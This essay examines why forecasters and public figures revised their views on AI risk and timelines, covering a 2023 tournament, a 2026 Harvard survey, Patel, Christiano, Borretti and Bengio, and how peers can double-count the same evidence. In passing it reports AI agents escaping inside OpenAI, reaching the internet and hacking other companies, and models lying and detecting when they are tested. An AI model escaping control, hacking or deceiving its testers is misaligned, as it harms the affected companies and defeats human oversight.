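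Although GPT-4 had just come out, nobody cited a specific achievement or harmful action by an AI system as the reason for a change. One concerned participant and one skeptic lowered their forecasts because of regulation, but the concerned participant expected it to make AI safer, while the skeptic expected it to make AI perform worse. Four of the nine skeptics changed their numbers at least partly to correct for a definition or a calculation, so their views of AI may not have changed much.

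### An hour with the argument at Harvard

Newcomers to the argument might react more strongly than the skeptics did. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a less experienced audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including the possibility that training on human writing makes language models easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

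About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were instructed to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out the policy response that had reassured some concerned participants in 2023.

The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

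| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits the idea that the standard arguments mostly persuade people who have not heard them before. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and someone whose view had just changed might have decided that they had known little beforehand. That would produce some of the same pattern. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people.

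There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who had just spent an hour listening to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely under their best estimate of the upward shift as under equal chances of moving up or down. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or were just being polite. It would have helped to poll a second audience that heard an equally good skeptic, and to ask everyone again a few months later.

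The audience also started with unusually high estimates. Its average before anyone spoke was more than three times the 16.2% average from AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if they left because the talk didn't impress them, the measured change is too large. The two researchers were the speaker and the moderator, so they had a stake in how the event went.

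Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but hearing one well-prepared case can also raise a newcomer's confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Sooner, but not necessarily more dangerous

In 2026, several writers on AI publicly shortened their timelines. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributed the change to AI's advance in mathematics, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled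 in speed, and debates with other people.

The results in mathematics needed an argument to connect them to AI research. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at developing new theories. Mathematicians care a lot about theories, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and it can find out by trying. If that is right, the skills used to solve a Millennium Prize problem should be even more useful in AI research. Someone who thinks the hard part of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth running could accept all the mathematical results and barely change their timeline.

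Patel also still accepts the main reason for the earlier forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result, but he now thinks they can automate AI research despite this.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, explains its revisions more systematically. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from METR's time horizons, which were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of what those measurements mean. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had impressed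 him, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to reach this milestone from three years to one.

The group's dates barely moved in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Then METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They named METR's study as the biggest reason. They took it to imply that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model from August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

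That advance forecast makes their explanation unusually credible, because readers can use it to check that the result should have surprised them. The size of the update is less certain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Three people whose view of the risk changed

Paul Christiano now gives roughly a 10% chance that AI will take over within a year. He is a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described a move from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless development slows. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at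 about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results and METR's study.

This large change in near-term risk may be mostly a change in timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that, apart from the dates, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Suppose someone thinks that if superintelligence arrives, there is a 30% chance of takeover that same year. If they raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives this year from 3% to 33%, their estimate of this year's takeover risk rises from about 1% to about 10%. Their view of how dangerous superintelligence is hasn't changed, and their forecast for 2100 might hardly move.

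In *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti describes going from generally optimistic to "extremely concerned" about the danger of AI. He had hoped alignment would be a normal engineering problem, partly because early language models seemed so human and understood morality well. He now thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has made newer models more capable but also harder to understand and worse aligned.

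Borretti cites serious incidents and links to METR's investigation of one involving OpenAI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, quickly reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Such incidents are good evidence that training can fail badly, but weaker evidence that models' behavior keeps getting worse, since Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulations.

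Much of Borretti's worry is about what could happen even without misaligned AI. He used to assume that people would want to stay in control. After seeing how readily people let AI write their papers and treat ChatGPT as an oracle, he came to expect them to hand over power voluntarily. He also argues that a state might stop supporting people whose work it no longer needs. He supports these conceptual arguments with many small observations, which another reader could interpret as people making ordinary use of a handy tool.

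Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has moved the other way. In January 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* reported that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recounts that he had started to worry with ChatGPT, when he realized that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated.

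On a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio said the problem comes from AI systems having goals that nobody chose. His proposed solution, Scientist AI, is a system without goals of its own that could advance knowledge and monitor other AIs. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. He hasn't concluded that current models are safe, and the interviewer Robert Wiblin describes him as disturbed by their willingness to lie and their ability to tell when they are being tested.

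Bengio's optimism therefore rests partly on a conceptual argument for a way to make future systems safe. He invented the idea, so he understands it better than most people but also has a stronger motive to believe in it. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he also becomes more hopeful that countries will cooperate as evidence of the risk builds up, so bad news about AI can make him more optimistic about the outcome.

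### Which reasons recur, and can we believe them?

The table sorts these reasons. The figures for 2023 count people, and someone who gave several reasons appears more than once.

| Reason | Concerned, 2023 | Skeptics, 2023 | Public changes of mind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | 0 | 1 | Patel, AI Futures Project, Christiano |
| Model behavior | 0 | 0 | Borretti |
| Policy response | 3 | 1 | Bengio |
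| New arguments or information about the past | 2 | 4 | Patel, Borretti, Bengio |
| Views of trusted peers | 0 | 3 | Patel |
| Correcting the number | 0 | 4 | None |

People who shortened their timelines usually cite capability results, and those who cite policy response mostly became less worried. New arguments appear in every column, often because someone needed one to interpret an observation. Almost no one cited model behavior in 2023, when there were few examples.

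Mathematics mattered more to Patel and Christiano than to the 2023 participants. The participants were forecasting catastrophe by 2100, while Patel was forecasting when superintelligence would arrive and Christiano was forecasting takeover within a year. Those two forecasts depend much more on whether AI is ahead of schedule.

People don't always know why they changed their minds, and may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, admits to being "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I'd be" for holding a given belief about AI. He likes markets and technology, and feels drawn to the views that go with them. Few people say this about themselves, so other people may have had similar motives even if they don't mention them.

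Participants wrote down the 2023 reasons during or soon after the study, whereas Borretti was describing a gradual shift, which is harder to remember accurately. Public accounts also overrepresent large changes, because someone whose estimate moved from 3% to 4% is unlikely to write an essay about it. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want AI companies to slow down or pause, and a frightening forecast helps make that case. That doesn't mean their reasons are insincere, but a handful of public accounts can't show how common each reason is.

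### When does following peers count the same evidence twice?

It makes sense to follow someone else's forecast when they know something you don't, or are better at judging what you both know. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gives Christiano's words "considerable weight" because of his standing as a safety researcher. This is reasonable, since Christiano has worked at both OpenAI and the US government's AI safety institute. But Häggström had begun shortening his own timelines a week earlier because of recent events. To the extent that Christiano was reacting to the same events, his forecast gives Häggström no reason to shorten them further.

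Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then decides that METR's study doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. Three commentators then say they read the same study and doubled their odds too. If the study is their only evidence, the reader's estimate should stay at 18%. Doubling again for each commentator would raise the odds to 16:9, or 64%, which would be right if each had separate evidence as strong as the study.

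The reader might still learn something from the commentators. If one of them knows much more about AI research and thinks the study should quadruple the odds, the reader could reasonably adopt that ratio and move to 4:9, or about 31%. The new ratio replaces the earlier doubling because it corrects the reader's interpretation of the same study.

The forecasts of November 2026 were far from independent. METR's study came out on November 5, and the AI Futures Project's update (November 10), Patel's essay (November 13) and the interview with Christiano (November 16) all drew on it. One of the update's methods was a simple model by Davidson, who had been revising his own views in response to METR. The group's members also influence one another. In August, Kokotajlo assumed that AI's help with coding was growing more slowly than company surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and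 another researcher. Agreement among these people is some evidence, but much weaker than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many of the November updates were people "fixing their failure to update previously". He asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. One answer is that AI companies benefit from seeming to advance quickly, so outside confirmation was useful. But if Mowshowitz is partly right, there was less new evidence than the number of November updates suggests.

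The skeptic who doubled their forecast in 2023 gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason. Averaging forecasts often works because people's separate errors cancel out. But the organizers had recruited half of this crowd because they expected those people to be very worried, which partly explains why most forecasts were higher than the skeptic's. The skeptic still had some reason to raise their forecast, because at roughly 0.01% it was also lower than those of most other skeptics.

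The same problem will matter in 2030 if skeptics look to the tournament's superforecasters for guidance. A skeptic who raises their forecast after an alarming METR finding, and again because the superforecasters reacted to it, will have counted the finding twice. But if each superforecaster waits for the others to move first, their median could stay too low as the evidence builds up.
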